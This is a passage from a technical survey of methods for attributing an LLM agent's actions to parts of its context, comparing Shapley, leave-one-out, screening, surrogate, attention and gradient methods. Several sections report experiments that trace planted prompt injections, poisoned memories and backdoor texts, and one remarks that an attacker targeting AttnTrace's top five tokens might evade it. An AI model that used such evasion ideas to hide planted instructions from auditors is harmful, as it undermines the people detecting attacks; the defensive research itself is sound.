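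The main weakness of Shapley values is that much of the score comes from contexts unlike any the agent would normally meet, such as a tool output without the request that led to it. When 20 components are added in random order, each one has a 50% chance of joining a context that contains at most nine of the other 19. Some implementations fill the gaps with typical values. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) omits such a step from its Shapley estimates for retrieved documents, because the step assumes that the documents are independent and in practice their content often overlaps. In its tests of three open models, document use was nearly all-or-nothing, with relevant documents scoring consistently high and the rest close to zero. In cases this clear, the choice between Shapley and Banzhaf values may matter little.

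Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared their estimator, ContextCite, with Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear surrogate with different weights on the masks. Removing ContextCite's top-scoring sentences lowered the probability of the response more than removing Kernel SHAP's, especially when both methods had few runs. This favours ContextCite for finding influential sentences with few runs, but it doesn't show which definition of a fair share is better.

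MaxShapley uses another language model, instead of rerunning the answering model, to divide the answer into key points and rate how well each source supports each point. A set of sources is valued at the sum of its best rating on each point, and the Shapley values can be computed exactly from the ratings. If the refund has two equally important key points, the delay and the policy, T would score 0.50 and each document 0.25. The formula handles redundancy well but can't represent that the policy had no effect without the delay. It also measures support for an answer rather than influence on it.

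### Equal scores for opposite interactions

A single score per component can hide whether components were redundant or synergistic. For example, three agents might each read two documents, A and B, and issue a refund with probability 0.10 if both are missing and 0.90 if both are present. The agents differ only in their refund probability when exactly one document is missing.

| | Either document is enough | Both are necessary | Effects add up |
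|---|---|---|---|
| Refund probability with one document | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Shapley value of each document | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Banzhaf value of each document | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Leave-one-out score of each document | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Share of variance from the interaction | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Interaction: f(both) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither) | −0.80 | +0.80 | 0 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf values are identical for all three agents, but someone who wants to prevent the refund needs to know which agent they have. They must remove both documents for the first agent, but removing either one is enough for the second. Sobol indices separate the third agent from the other two, but not the first from the second. Only the leave-one-out scores and the signed interaction in the last row distinguish all three.

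With more than two components, the analyst averages each pair's signed interaction over the states of the others. In the refund example, this gives −0.43 for D1 with D2 and +0.43 for T with either document. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers*, a 2026 benchmark of search systems, similarly reports Shapley values for each system and a separate measure for each pair, which shows whether the two provide overlapping or complementary information. An audit could likewise list the largest signed interactions next to the scores. Twenty components form 190 pairs, but most of their interactions should be close to zero if the action depends on only a few components.

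### A factorial experiment on tool calls

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, used a full factorial experiment to measure interactions between the parts of harmful requests to agents. They divided each of 147 requests into a topic (such as a controlled substance), an operation (such as explaining how to produce it) and a specificity phrase (such as "step by step"). GPT-4o then wrote versions with each combination of parts, replacing a missing topic or operation with neutral wording and deleting a missing specificity phrase. Every version asked the agent to use the same web page, and the researchers recorded whether the agent called the tool that fetches the page.

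Across seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the agents called the tool for an average of 86.3 percent of the neutral versions and 48.8 percent of the original requests. Nawal and colleagues report main effects of 19 percentage points for the operation, 8 for the topic and 7 for specificity. These are differences in the average calling rate, not shares of the variance, so they are Banzhaf values with the sign reversed. The paper's eight averages are enough to calculate the other measures too. All figures in the table are falls in the calling rate, in percentage points.

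| Part of the request | Added to the neutral version | Average over all combinations | Shapley value | Compared with removing it from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 12.3 | 19.1 | 20.2 | 32.8 |
| Topic | 1.5 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 21.8 |
| Specificity | 3.0 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 17.5 |
| Sum | 16.8 | 34.1 | 37.5 | 72.1 |

Together, the harmful topic, the harmful operation and the demand for detail lower the models' calling rate by 37.5 points, more than twice the sum of their separate effects on the neutral version. The topic has almost no effect by itself, but removing it from the original request raises the rate by 21.8 points. On the logit scale, the joint effect is still 1.6 times the sum of the separate ones, so the rate's ceiling near 86 percent doesn't fully explain the interaction.

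Interactions account for only about 15 percent of the variance in the eight averages. An additive surrogate could therefore reach an R² of 0.85 and still predict a calling rate of 57 percent for the original request, when the actual rate is 49 percent. The variance weights all eight versions equally, but an auditor investigating a real request cares mainly about the original.

Averaging also hides differences between models. For GPT-4.1, which the researchers tested separately, interactions account for about 30 percent of the variance. It called the tool for 47 percent of the original requests, but for at least 78 percent in every version that lacked one or more parts. For Mistral-7B, the operation made calls more likely on average. Interactions with opposite signs can cancel in an average over models or requests, so the 15 percent figure doesn't measure how strong interactions were in individual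 decisions.

Nawal and colleagues warn that replacing an operation in a request changes its meaning, its vocabulary and sometimes how natural it sounds, so they don't attribute the 19 points to harmfulness alone. A second language model judged all three parts to be correctly identified in only 86 of the 134 requests it assessed, but restricting the analysis to those 86 left the main effects almost unchanged.

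### Interactions under small changes in format

Interactions measured in one prompt may not survive a trivial change to it. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions, using templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. They masked the words of each question and its answer options in every combination, and calculated the interaction of each set S of words as

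I_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |R|) × f(R), summed over all subsets R of S,

where f(R) is the logit of the correct answer when only the words in R remain. They also extracted interactions in which any one of several words is enough.

One question was which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template lowered the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" only from 0.62 to 0.61, but it lowered the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" from 0.52 to −0.06. The model's answer changed from right to wrong.

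Qin and colleagues counted an interaction as stable if it kept its sign and neither more than doubled nor fell by more than half. Across the tests, when a change of template altered the answer, about half the large interactions reversed their sign and fewer than 7 percent remained stable. Even when the answer stayed the same, most large interactions were unstable. Interactions among many words were the least stable. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions had more stable interactions, mainly because their interactions among few words were more stable.

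Part of the instability may come from the formula. Computing an interaction among ten words requires adding and subtracting 1,024 measurements. If a new template shifted each measurement by a small random amount, independently of the others, the interaction would typically shift by 32 times as much. A Fourier coefficient averages the measurements, so small random shifts largely cancel. The two quantities can also differ without any random shifts, because Qin and colleagues measure interactions relative to an empty context. In the refund example, their formula gives exactly zero for the interaction between D1 and D2, since neither document has any effect without T. The redundancy between the documents appears only in the term for all three components.

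The experiment also masked single words, which interact more strongly than whole documents are likely to, so it does not show that capitalising a heading would remove the redundancy between two copies of a refund policy. An analyst can check this by changing the heading, repeating the four runs that keep T and vary the two documents, and seeing whether the interaction is still negative.

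## How many model runs an attribution needs

Checking the interaction between two documents took four runs, but analysing a whole context takes many more. The number depends on how many components the context has and what the analyst wants to know about them.

| Result | Runs for n components | n = 20 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out scores | n + 1 | 21 | 101 |
| Morris screening, with r = 10 rounds | r(n + 1) | 210 | 1,010 |
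| Main and total effects, with N = 1,000 | N(n + 2) | 22,000 | 102,000 |
| The score of every mask | 2^n | 1,048,576 | about 10^30 |

The third row is the usual way to estimate Sobol indices. The analyst draws two independent lists of N random masks and runs the model on both. Then, for each component, the analyst runs the first list again with that component's states copied from the second. Comparing these scores with the first list's gives the total effect, and comparing them with the second list's gives the main effect. Because a component is either present or absent, about half of the copied states match the originals and need no new run, so 20 components need only about 12,000 runs when N = 1,000. But that N is modest. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) reports that estimating one input's index to within 10 percent can take up to 10,000 runs.

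Suppose each of the 20 components has 2,500 tokens, so the full context has 50,000. Leave-one-out runs the model once on the full context and once on each of 20 versions with 47,500 tokens, for a total of one million tokens. Random masks leave out half the text on average, so 22,000 of them come to 550 million tokens. These figures are for a single action, and an agent may take hundreds.

### Screening out what doesn't matter

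Engineers reduce the number of model runs in three main ways. They screen out inputs with little influence, test inputs in groups, or fit an emulator, an approximation of the model that takes little compute to query. Researchers have developed versions of all three for language models.

The best-known screening method, which the statistician Max Morris published in 1991, repeats a one-at-a-time experiment from several random starting points. For a context, it works like this:

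1. Start from a random mask.
2. Go through the components in random order. Remove each one if it is present or restore it if it is absent, leave it that way, and record how much its presence changes the action score.
3. Repeat the whole procedure from r different masks.

Each round takes n + 1 runs and gives one "elementary effect" per component. For each component, the analyst then calculates the mean absolute value of its effects and the standard deviation of the effects themselves.

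Iooss and Lemaître apply the method to a simple model of a river that may overflow a dyke. The model has eight inputs, so five rounds took 45 runs. Three inputs had no influence on either the overflow or the cost, which left five to study in detail. Iooss and Lemaître justify screening on the grounds that only a few inputs usually matter in practice.

In the refund example, with enough rounds, the average effect is 0.64 for the tool output T and 0.21 for each policy document, and the standard deviation is 0.37 for all three. The screening therefore keeps the documents, although leave-one-out gave them zero. The standard deviation is also easier to interpret here than in engineering. Francom and Nachtsheim point out that a large spread can mean either an interaction or a curved response to a single input. A component here is either present or absent, so it can't have a curved response, and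 if the score isn't noisy, any spread comes from interactions.

Morris screening gives less detail than Sobol indices, but *Sensitivity analysis and uncertainty quantification of 1D models of the pulmonary circulation* (2018) cites earlier work showing that its results agree well with total effects. For on/off components we can make the connection exact:

total effect of i = (average squared elementary effect of i) / (4 × Var(f)).

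This gives 0.80 for T, the same 12/15 as before. If every round instead starts from the empty context and only adds components, the average elementary effect estimates the Shapley value with the same number of runs.

Ten rounds can still miss a component that matters. When two documents state the rule, each makes a difference only if T is present and the other document is absent. This happens in a quarter of rounds, so the chance of missing a given document in all ten is 6 percent. That chance rises to 26 percent with three documents and 73 percent with five. Removing each component and each pair of components in turn from the full context takes 211 runs, almost the same number as ten rounds. This method would always reveal the documents' effect if two stated the rule, but never if three did.

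Francom and Nachtsheim also describe designs that need only about two runs per input. They consist mostly of pairs of opposite runs, in which every input that is high in one is low in the other. In their example, 25 runs were enough to identify five influential parameters out of ten, along with several interactions. These designs give each input three levels and a component has only two, but the pairing still works for masks. Switching every component to its opposite state reverses the sign of each Fourier term with an odd number of components and leaves the others unchanged. The difference between the two scores therefore contains the main effects but no interactions between two components. An analyst fitting a linear surrogate could pair the masks this way without any extra model runs.

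### Searching in groups

Screening still tests every component separately. With hundreds of components, starting with groups may take fewer runs. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) surveys screening methods, including sequential bifurcation, in which engineers test inputs in groups and keep subdividing the groups until they isolate the influential inputs. If only one component out of 1,024 matters, ten rounds of halving will find it. But if the effects of a group's members cancel out, the search drops the whole group.

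*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a group search to find the K texts that contributed most to an output, with K = 5 by default. It splits the context into at most 2K groups, scores each group, keeps the K highest-scoring groups, halves those and repeats until each group is a single text. The scores can come from any attribution method. With Shapley values estimated from 20 random orders, a context of 200 texts takes about 1,200 runs, compared with 4,000 for scoring every text separately. Later runs are also shorter because they leave out the discarded text.

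In one experiment, documents of about 11,000 words contained a malicious instruction planted five times, and each method had to name five passages of 100 words. Precision is the share of named passages that contained planted text, and recall is the share of passages with planted text that the method named. Some copies of the instruction ran across two passages, so more than five passages contained planted text and recall could not reach 1.

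| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| ContextCite, 500 masks | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 |
| Shapley values, 5 orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| Shapley values, 20 orders | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1,876 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |

Leave-one-out did badly because four other copies of the instruction remained whenever it removed one. TracLLM was as accurate as the slower Shapley estimate in about a fifth of the time. The method in the last row measures how likely the output is when the model reads one passage alone. It did as well as TracLLM in a hundredth of the time, and it works here because each planted instruction is enough to produce the output by itself.

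Scoring each text alone fails when two texts are effective only together. In another test, one planted text gave Bob's favourite phrase and another told the model to answer with that phrase. Scoring each text alone found 14 percent of the planted texts, while TracLLM found 95 percent. A group search that scores each group alone has the same weakness. If T is in one group and the policy documents are in another, neither group by itself produces a refund, so the search may discard either or both. Shapley values avoid this because they also measure each group in combination with others. K must still be large enough, because with K = 1 the search has to drop either T or the policy documents, and the remaining context can't produce the refund.

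Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM with exact Shapley values finds every relevant text when the output needs all of a set of texts, or when any one of them is enough. In both cases, K must be at least the size of the set. The refund fits neither case, since it needs T and either D1 or D2. Suppose T and D1 start in the same group and D2 in another. When the first group is present, the refund is already likely without D2, and when that group is absent, D2 can't produce a refund. The group with D2 therefore scores exactly zero, and the search may well drop it. The final list would then include T and D1, but not D2.

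The obvious checks would not expose this mistake, because T and D1 are enough for the refund and removing both prevents it. The analyst has to remove D1 alone, once from the shortened context and once from the full one. The refund probability falls to 0.05 in the shortened context but stays at 0.90 in the full one, so something the search discarded must be able to replace D1. Repeating this test for every text on the list takes only about 2K extra runs.

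TracLLM also averages only the largest fifth of each group's Shapley contributions, rather than all of them, because a text that completes a chain of reasoning makes a difference only when the rest of the chain is already there. In one test, this raised precision and recall from 0.78 to 0.90. For the refund, it would raise each document's score from 0.14 to 0.71, much closer to T's 0.85. However, an irrelevant text whose contributions vary randomly around zero also gets a positive score, because only its largest contributions count.

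### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Liu and colleagues keep leave-one-out as the goal and reduce the cost of computing it. Their system, AttriBoT, combines three techniques.

The first is caching. A language model processes text from left to right, and its internal results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the analyst removes component 15, the stored results for the first 14 are still valid. Reusing stored results reduces the work for the 20-component context from 1,000,000 tokens to 525,000. Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of 1.6 rather than 2. Caching doesn't depend on how the components affect the action, and it changes the scores only through rounding. It helps much less with random masks, which on average keep only about one component before the first gap.

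The second technique is to score whole paragraphs first and then only the sentences in the best ones. Suppose a document has ten paragraphs of ten sentences. Leave-one-out on the sentences takes 101 runs. Scoring the paragraphs takes 11 runs, and scoring the 20 sentences in the best two takes another 21, each on a fifth of the text. The model reads about a seventh as many tokens in total. The method assumes that an important sentence makes its paragraph important. This assumption fails when two paragraphs state the same rule, because removing either one changes nothing. Both are then discarded in the first stage, and the action is no longer likely in the context that remains. One run on the shortened context can detect this.

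The third technique uses a smaller model from the same family in place of the large one. The small model only needs to assign a probability to the large model's response, not produce the response itself. On HotpotQA, scores from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter target, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. The small model can also shortlist sources for the large one to score. When the 8-billion-parameter model kept its top ten, the list included 85 percent of the sources that stood out for the large model. That is good for a method that uses so little compute, but it still misses about one important source in seven.

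A stand-in is most likely to mislead when the two models know different things. In the experiments by Abbas and colleagues, the largest Qwen model answered from memory far more often than the smallest. A small model may therefore depend on a passage that the large one didn't need. The two models may also differ in which planted instructions they obey.

Together, the three techniques can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so attributing a response takes less time than generating it. At this speed, agreement with human annotations of the important sentences on HotpotQA fell by only about 10 percent. But AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, so if the context contains two copies of a policy, both would still score close to zero.

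### Surrogates with interactions

An emulator saves runs because the engineer runs the real model only enough times to fit the emulator. Francom and Nachtsheim fitted an emulator to 1,000 runs of their model of stress in a material. Its main and total effects matched those computed directly from two million runs, whereas the direct method was unreliable with only 1,000. The emulators they recommend need roughly 10 to 1,000 runs per input, depending on the type.

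ContextCite's linear surrogate needs few runs, but it can't represent interactions between components. Adding a term for every possible interaction is impractical, since 100 components have about 75 million possible groups of five. SPEX and ProxySPEX assume that only a few interactions matter and look for those.

Kang and colleagues designed SPEX's masks so that the scores reveal which interactions are large. The method has three parts:

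1. It sets up eight switches, each of which controls a random selection of components, and runs all 256 combinations of switch settings. The 256 scores yield 256 sums of Fourier coefficients. If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one of them.
2. It repeats the 256 runs with some additional components switched to their opposite state. A coefficient changes sign if its interaction includes an odd number of these components, so each repeat gives one piece of information about which components are in the interaction.
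3. It chooses the additional components according to an error-correcting code, of the kind that engineers use to send messages over noisy channels. The number of repeats then grows with the logarithm of n instead of n itself.

SPEX does all of this three times with different switches, in case two large coefficients end up in the same sum. The total is about 3 × 256 × 5 × log(n) runs, where 5 is roughly the largest number of components in an interaction that the code can identify. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at about 20,000 for 100 components. The formula gives only one and a half times as many runs for 1,000 components, but it gives more than 10,000 even for 20. SPEX is therefore better suited to long inputs, where its surrogate predicted the scores of new random masks up to 20 percent better than methods without interactions.

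ProxySPEX reaches the same accuracy with about a tenth of the runs by assuming that interactions are hierarchical. Under this assumption, if three components have a large joint effect, some of the pairs and single components among them probably have large effects too. Butler and colleagues draw ordinary random masks and fit a surrogate made of boosted decision trees, which are many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. They then convert the trees into Fourier coefficients and keep the largest, about 200 in their tests. For n components, they used 2 to 8 times n × log2(n) masks, or about 1,300 to 5,300 masks for 100 components.

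In tests on film reviews, two question-answering datasets and captioned images, ProxySPEX predicted the scores of new masks about 15 to 25 percent better than a linear surrogate fitted to the same masks. Its advantage grew with the number of masks, because the linear surrogate stopped improving.

To check the hierarchy assumption, they took the largest interactions that SPEX had found in 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. They removed one component at a time from each interaction and counted how often the smaller set was also among the largest. This happened more than 80 percent of the time, which supports the assumption for those two tasks, although the check excluded any interactions that SPEX missed, and those might not fit the assumption.

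Searching for interactions can reveal causes that individual scores miss. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the trolley problem that GPT-4o mini answered correctly only 8 percent of the time, even though the right answer was obvious. Shapley-based scores attributed the errors to the word "trolley", but replacing it with synonyms made little difference. SPEX found an interaction among four words: "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley". When the researchers replaced all four, the error rate fell almost to zero.

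The hierarchy assumption fails for an agent that acts only if exactly one of two notes is in its context. Neither note has a main effect, so a decision tree gains nothing by splitting on either one first and may never capture their combined effect on the action.

The assumption that only a few interactions matter fails when there are many copies of the same information. If five documents state the refund rule, the refund probability has one large Fourier coefficient, 0.41 for T, and 62 small ones of 0.013 each, including those for interactions among all five documents, with and without T. No small set of coefficients captures this pattern. Random masks also provide little evidence of it, because the five documents together account for so little of the variance. A surrogate could therefore fit random masks well while ignoring the documents.

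### Leave-one-out from gradients

A model's gradient measures how the action score responds to a slight change in each component, and one computation gives the responses for all components. Iooss and Lemaître note that engineers use a similar technique for climate and ocean models with very many inputs. Deleting a document is a larger change, so its effect can differ from what the gradient predicts. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) show how to estimate leave-one-out scores from gradients with a guaranteed bound on the error.

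They give each component a weight w_i between 0, fully present, and 1, deleted. Intermediate values partly hide the component from the model's attention mechanism. They then write the action score as a Taylor series around the full context:

φ(w) = φ(0) + terms of degree 1 + terms of degree 2 + …

The gradient gives the terms of degree 1 exactly. To estimate the rest, the algorithm computes how the gradient changes along random directions. Each direction gives a noisy estimate for every component, and the algorithm averages these after discarding the most extreme values. Finally, it deletes the components with the noisiest estimates one by one and measures their scores directly.

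The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability. Let ‖T_r‖ be the overall size of the coefficients of degree r, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. The score is stable if, for every B > 0 and every r ≥ 1,

‖T_r‖ ≤ α(B) / B^r,

where α(B) doesn't grow with the length of the context. Terms of high degree must therefore shrink very quickly. If they do, the algorithm estimates all n leave-one-out scores with an error proportional to ε, using a number of model evaluations of order

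min(n, √log(1/ε) / ε).

Apart from the cap at n, this doesn't depend on the number of components. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm restricted to the same kinds of evaluation can do better by more than a constant factor.

But the constant is large. For an error of α(4)/16 with 99 percent confidence, the settings in the proof require about 19,500 evaluations, most of which take more computation than an ordinary run. If there are fewer components than that, the algorithm computes every leave-one-out score directly. The guarantee could save runs for someone scoring each token of a 50,000-token context, but not for someone scoring 20 documents. The analyst also needs access to the model's gradients, which rules out closed models.

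Liaw and colleagues tested the algorithm on one prompt with 12 passages, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and far fewer evaluations than the proof requires. They call these experiments "extremely minimal". The coefficients shrank over the first four degrees, as stability requires, but only after they set aside the passage with the answer and measured its effect directly. An action that switches abruptly as a component fades out would have large high-degree terms, and the components that decide an action may be the most likely to cause such switches.

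### Tests on agents

Only one of these experiments, by Wang and colleagues, involved an agent. The agent answered questions about health records, and its context included 50 past experiences from its memory. The researchers planted three malicious ones and used five methods to design the attack's trigger phrase. The five experiences TracLLM ranked highest included 98 to 100 percent of the planted ones. Removing those five cut the attack's success rate from 74–93 percent to 0–7 percent.

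This is good evidence that group search can find a few strong, deliberately planted causes among 50 similar entries. It is weaker evidence about ordinary actions, whose causes may be spread over instructions, tool outputs and earlier reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested AttriBoT on question answering and argue that the results should apply to other tasks, because many can be posed as questions about a text. But agents often copy information from one step to the next, as when a model repeats a tool's output in its reasoning. This redundancy makes AttriBoT's paragraph stage fail and can cause errors in TracLLM. Tool calls and their replies also depend on each other more than neighbouring paragraphs usually do. The factorial experiment by Nawal and colleagues measured interactions in agents, but its three components are too few to show whether most interactions in a long context are negligible.

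With about 20 components, an auditor can avoid most of these assumptions. Removing each component and each pair in turn takes 211 runs and about 9.6 million tokens for the 50,000-token context, less than a fiftieth of the tokens needed for the Sobol indices. With 200 components, the same design would take 20,101 runs, so the auditor would have to use larger components or rely on one of the shortcuts.

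## Attribution without re-running the model

An auditor who can't run the model thousands more times may find evidence in the original run, such as the model's attention weights or text that the action shares with the context. The auditor can also prompt the model to explain its action. These methods are fast, but none of them directly shows what the agent would have done without a given component of the context. A component may score high because it resembles the action or because the model attended to it, even if it had no effect on the action.

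### Attention weights

Before a model generates a token, the attention heads in each of its layers combine information from the earlier tokens. A head gives token j the weight

a_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q · k_i / √d),

where q is a list of d numbers computed from the current position and k_j is a list of d numbers computed from token j. The weights in each head add up to one. The model computes them anyway, so an analyst can average them over all heads and all tokens of the action, and use the averages as attribution scores.

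A token with a large attention weight may still have little influence. The head uses the weights to average the tokens' value vectors, so a token with a very small value vector contributes little whatever its weight. Attention weights can also miss indirect influence, because information moves between tokens. For example, if the agent takes a rule from document D1 and writes "the policy allows a refund" in its reasoning, the refund call may attend to that sentence and hardly at all to D1.

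Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, address part of the problem by working out which heads are informative. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, had to find the length of a football player's shortest field goal in a match report. One head gave high weights to 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of his three field goals, while two other heads focused on apparently unrelated words. Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient θ_h for each head h and scores component i as

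score(i) = Σ_h θ_h × A_h(i),

where A_h(i) is the total attention from head h to the component's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the response. To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples and hid about half the text at random, 32 times for each example. They then chose the coefficients that made the summed scores of the visible text correlate best with the logit of the response.

This training takes about 64,000 runs but is done only once per model. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of a single run. In tests on summaries, question answering and the model's own reasoning, AT2 predicted the effects of removing text about as well as surrogates fitted separately to each example. If each of those surrogates needs 32 runs, AT2 requires less total computation after about 2,000 actions.

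AT2 is meant to measure influence, because it learns from the effects of removing text. But its scores form an additive surrogate, which in the refund example can explain at most 73 percent of the variance. Fitting by correlation also doesn't determine the scale of the scores, so they can rank components but can't be used to predict how far the probability would fall if a component were removed. The choice of training examples matters too. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses attention in a similar way to attribute text to regions of an image, but learns only from cases that the model answered correctly, which would be a poor basis for auditing mistakes.

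### AttnTrace

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, need no training and instead change how they average the weights. They observed that attention within a passage is concentrated on a few tokens, such as full stops, where the model may collect information about the whole sentence. They also observed that when several passages push towards the same output, the attention is spread across them and each gets less. AttnTrace has three steps:

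1. Draw 40 percent of the passages at random and run the model on them, followed by the recorded output.
2. Average each token's attention over all heads and output tokens, and score each passage by the mean of its five highest tokens.
3. Repeat this for 30 random samples and average each passage's scores.

The researchers planted text in the context and used each method to pick the five passages most responsible for the output. The table shows the share of those passages that contained planted text, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The results for injected instructions come from the same test as the earlier comparison of TracLLM with other methods, and those for false documents come from a separate test with 50 retrieved passages per question.

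| Method | Injected instructions | Seconds | False documents | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.77 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 3 | 0.66 | 2 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 4 | 0.77 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.80 | 135 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 22 | 0.95 | 8 |

AttnTrace was the most accurate in both tests and much faster than TracLLM. With a Qwen model, AttnTrace and TracLLM were about equal on injected instructions, and AttnTrace was again better on false documents. AT2 did worse than plain averaging on the false documents, perhaps because the most informative heads differ between tasks. But the tests count every planted passage as a cause, even if the model relied on only some of them, so a method that measured influence perfectly could still get an imperfect score.

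It is less clear why the random samples help. Wang, Geng and colleagues found that the largest weight on any planted token fell as they planted more copies. But within a single head, if the products q · k stay the same, an extra copy shrinks all the other weights by the same factor and can't change their order, so the benefit must come from something else, such as averaging over heads. The published formula divides each passage's total by 30, although a passage appears in only about 12 samples. A passage that appears in 15 samples therefore scores 25 percent more than one that gets the same attention per sample but appears in 12. Dividing by the number of appearances would fix this.

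AttnTrace does rerun the model, but on shorter contexts. Its 30 samples together contain as much text as 12 full contexts, or 600,000 tokens for a context of 50,000. That total stays the same however many components the context has, while leave-one-out without caching needs a million tokens for 20 components and about ten million for 200. The same 30 runs can also give the probability of the recorded output under 30 random masks, nearly as many as the 32 that ContextCite used. An analyst could fit a surrogate to these probabilities with little extra computation and check whether the passages with the most attention are also the ones whose removal makes the action less likely.

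The results on closed models show why this check is worthwhile. AttnTrace couldn't access these models' attention weights, so it used the Llama model to trace outputs from five of them, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 3.5. With three injected instructions per context, it found 87 to 92 percent of the passages that contained them, compared with 93 percent for Llama's own outputs. Llama's attention can't show which text GPT-4o-mini attended to, so AttnTrace must work largely by finding text that would lead a typical model to the output. For injected instructions, this text is usually the real cause, and removing the passages AttnTrace identified almost eliminated the attacks. But when an agent issues an ordinary refund, several passages might fit the action equally well.

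Across five kinds of backdoor attack on an agent, AttnTrace found 94 to 100 percent of the planted texts, and removing the texts it identified cut the attacks' success rate from 76–93 percent to 2–7 percent. The researchers also tried to write malicious text that would attract little attention, but AttnTrace still ranked it first every time the attack succeeded. However, they minimised the average attention over all the text's tokens, while AttnTrace uses only the five tokens with the most attention. An attacker who targeted those five might do better.

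Unlike masks, attention can provide evidence about which copy of the refund rule the model used. If the heads that retrieve facts attend to D1 but not to D2, this is some evidence that the rule came from D1.

### Gradients and curvature

Gradients can also be used directly as attribution scores. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The token's saliency is the total size of the gradient of the action's log-probability with respect to those numbers. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every token, but the backward pass requires the model's weights and extra memory for intermediate results from each layer.

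Saliency can miss a strong cause when the action is nearly certain. Suppose the tool output T raises the refund's logit by 10, from −3.1 to 6.9. The refund probability is then 0.043 without T and 0.999 with it, so removing T lowers the log-probability by 3.1. But when T is gradually scaled down, the log-probability at first falls at a rate of only 10 × (1 − 0.999) = 0.01, so the gradient understates T's effect by a factor of about 300. The gradient of the logit would give the correct value of 10, but only because T's effect on the logit is linear in this example.

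In the AttnTrace experiments, using gradients to find planted text gave a precision of 0.06 for injected instructions and 0.33 for false documents, well below the precision of average attention.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that the curvature of the log-probability can reveal influence where the gradient vanishes. Their score for token i is

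score(i) = M_i × (β S_i + γ I_i),

where β and γ are weights that the analyst chooses, and the other terms are:

- M_i is the token's share of the attention that reaches the output token through all the layers, adjusted for the size of the value vectors.
- S_i measures the curvature of the output token's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding.
- I_i measures how far the probabilities of all possible output tokens shift when the analyst masks token i.

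Adding a curvature term doesn't solve the problem of near-certainty. In the refund example, it raises the predicted fall in log-probability from 0.01 to 0.06, still far below 3.1. Pramanik and colleagues illustrate their argument with the function log(1 + e^z), whose slope is close to zero when z is very negative, but its curvature there is even smaller.

The third term, I_i, does capture such a cause, because it comes from an ordinary perturbation experiment that masks a token and re-runs the model. HETA therefore needs a run for every token, as well as estimating the curvature. The Hessian, the full table of second derivatives, would have about 17 trillion entries for a context of 1,000 tokens with embeddings of 4,096 numbers. HETA avoids storing it by computing its product with random vectors, but this takes one or more extra computations for each token. Because the score is multiplied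 by M_i, a token also gets a low score if little attention flows from it, even when masking it changes the output.

To test HETA, the researchers combined 2,000 pairs of passages, one from a story and one from a science text that answered a question. They subtracted the scores of important tokens in the story from those in the science text. HETA had the highest values on all four models, from 4.25 to 5.10, compared with 3.35 to 3.78 for the best competing method. These values are hard to interpret because the researchers state that each paragraph's scores add up to one, and HETA's scores are never negative, so the difference shouldn't exceed one. A method also gets a higher value for finding the text that contains the answer, whether or not the model needed it.

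### Tracing reused text

*LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) traces an agent's output to its sources without access to the model. The system runs alongside the agent and compares each output sentence with the system prompt, the user's messages, web pages, tool results and stored memories. In each document, it looks for the stretch of words closest in meaning to the output sentence. It names the document with the best match as the source and uses the similarity as a measure of confidence. It attributes the remainder to the model's own knowledge.

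In one recorded session, a sentence received 72 percent for the user's prompt and 28 percent for the model. The 28 percent is what remains after subtracting the sentence's similarity to the prompt, not a measurement of what the model knew. A looser paraphrase of the same prompt would therefore appear to contain more of the model's own knowledge.

For three models that answered questions in Chinese from web pages, LMLineage correctly identified the type of source (the user, the web or the model) for 66 to 79 percent of sentences. When the researchers joined these cases into longer sessions, accuracy fell to 55 to 63 percent, and attribution took about a second per turn. A common error was to confuse a web page with the user's question, which is usually about the same topic. The reference labels are also based on reading each sentence and judging which text it drew on, not on removing sources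 and rerunning the model.

Reused text is strong evidence of influence when the model could hardly have guessed it. If a refund call contains a ten-digit order number that appears in only one tool output, that output almost certainly supplied the number. The evidence is much weaker for common facts, which the model may have known already, and for facts that appear in several documents.

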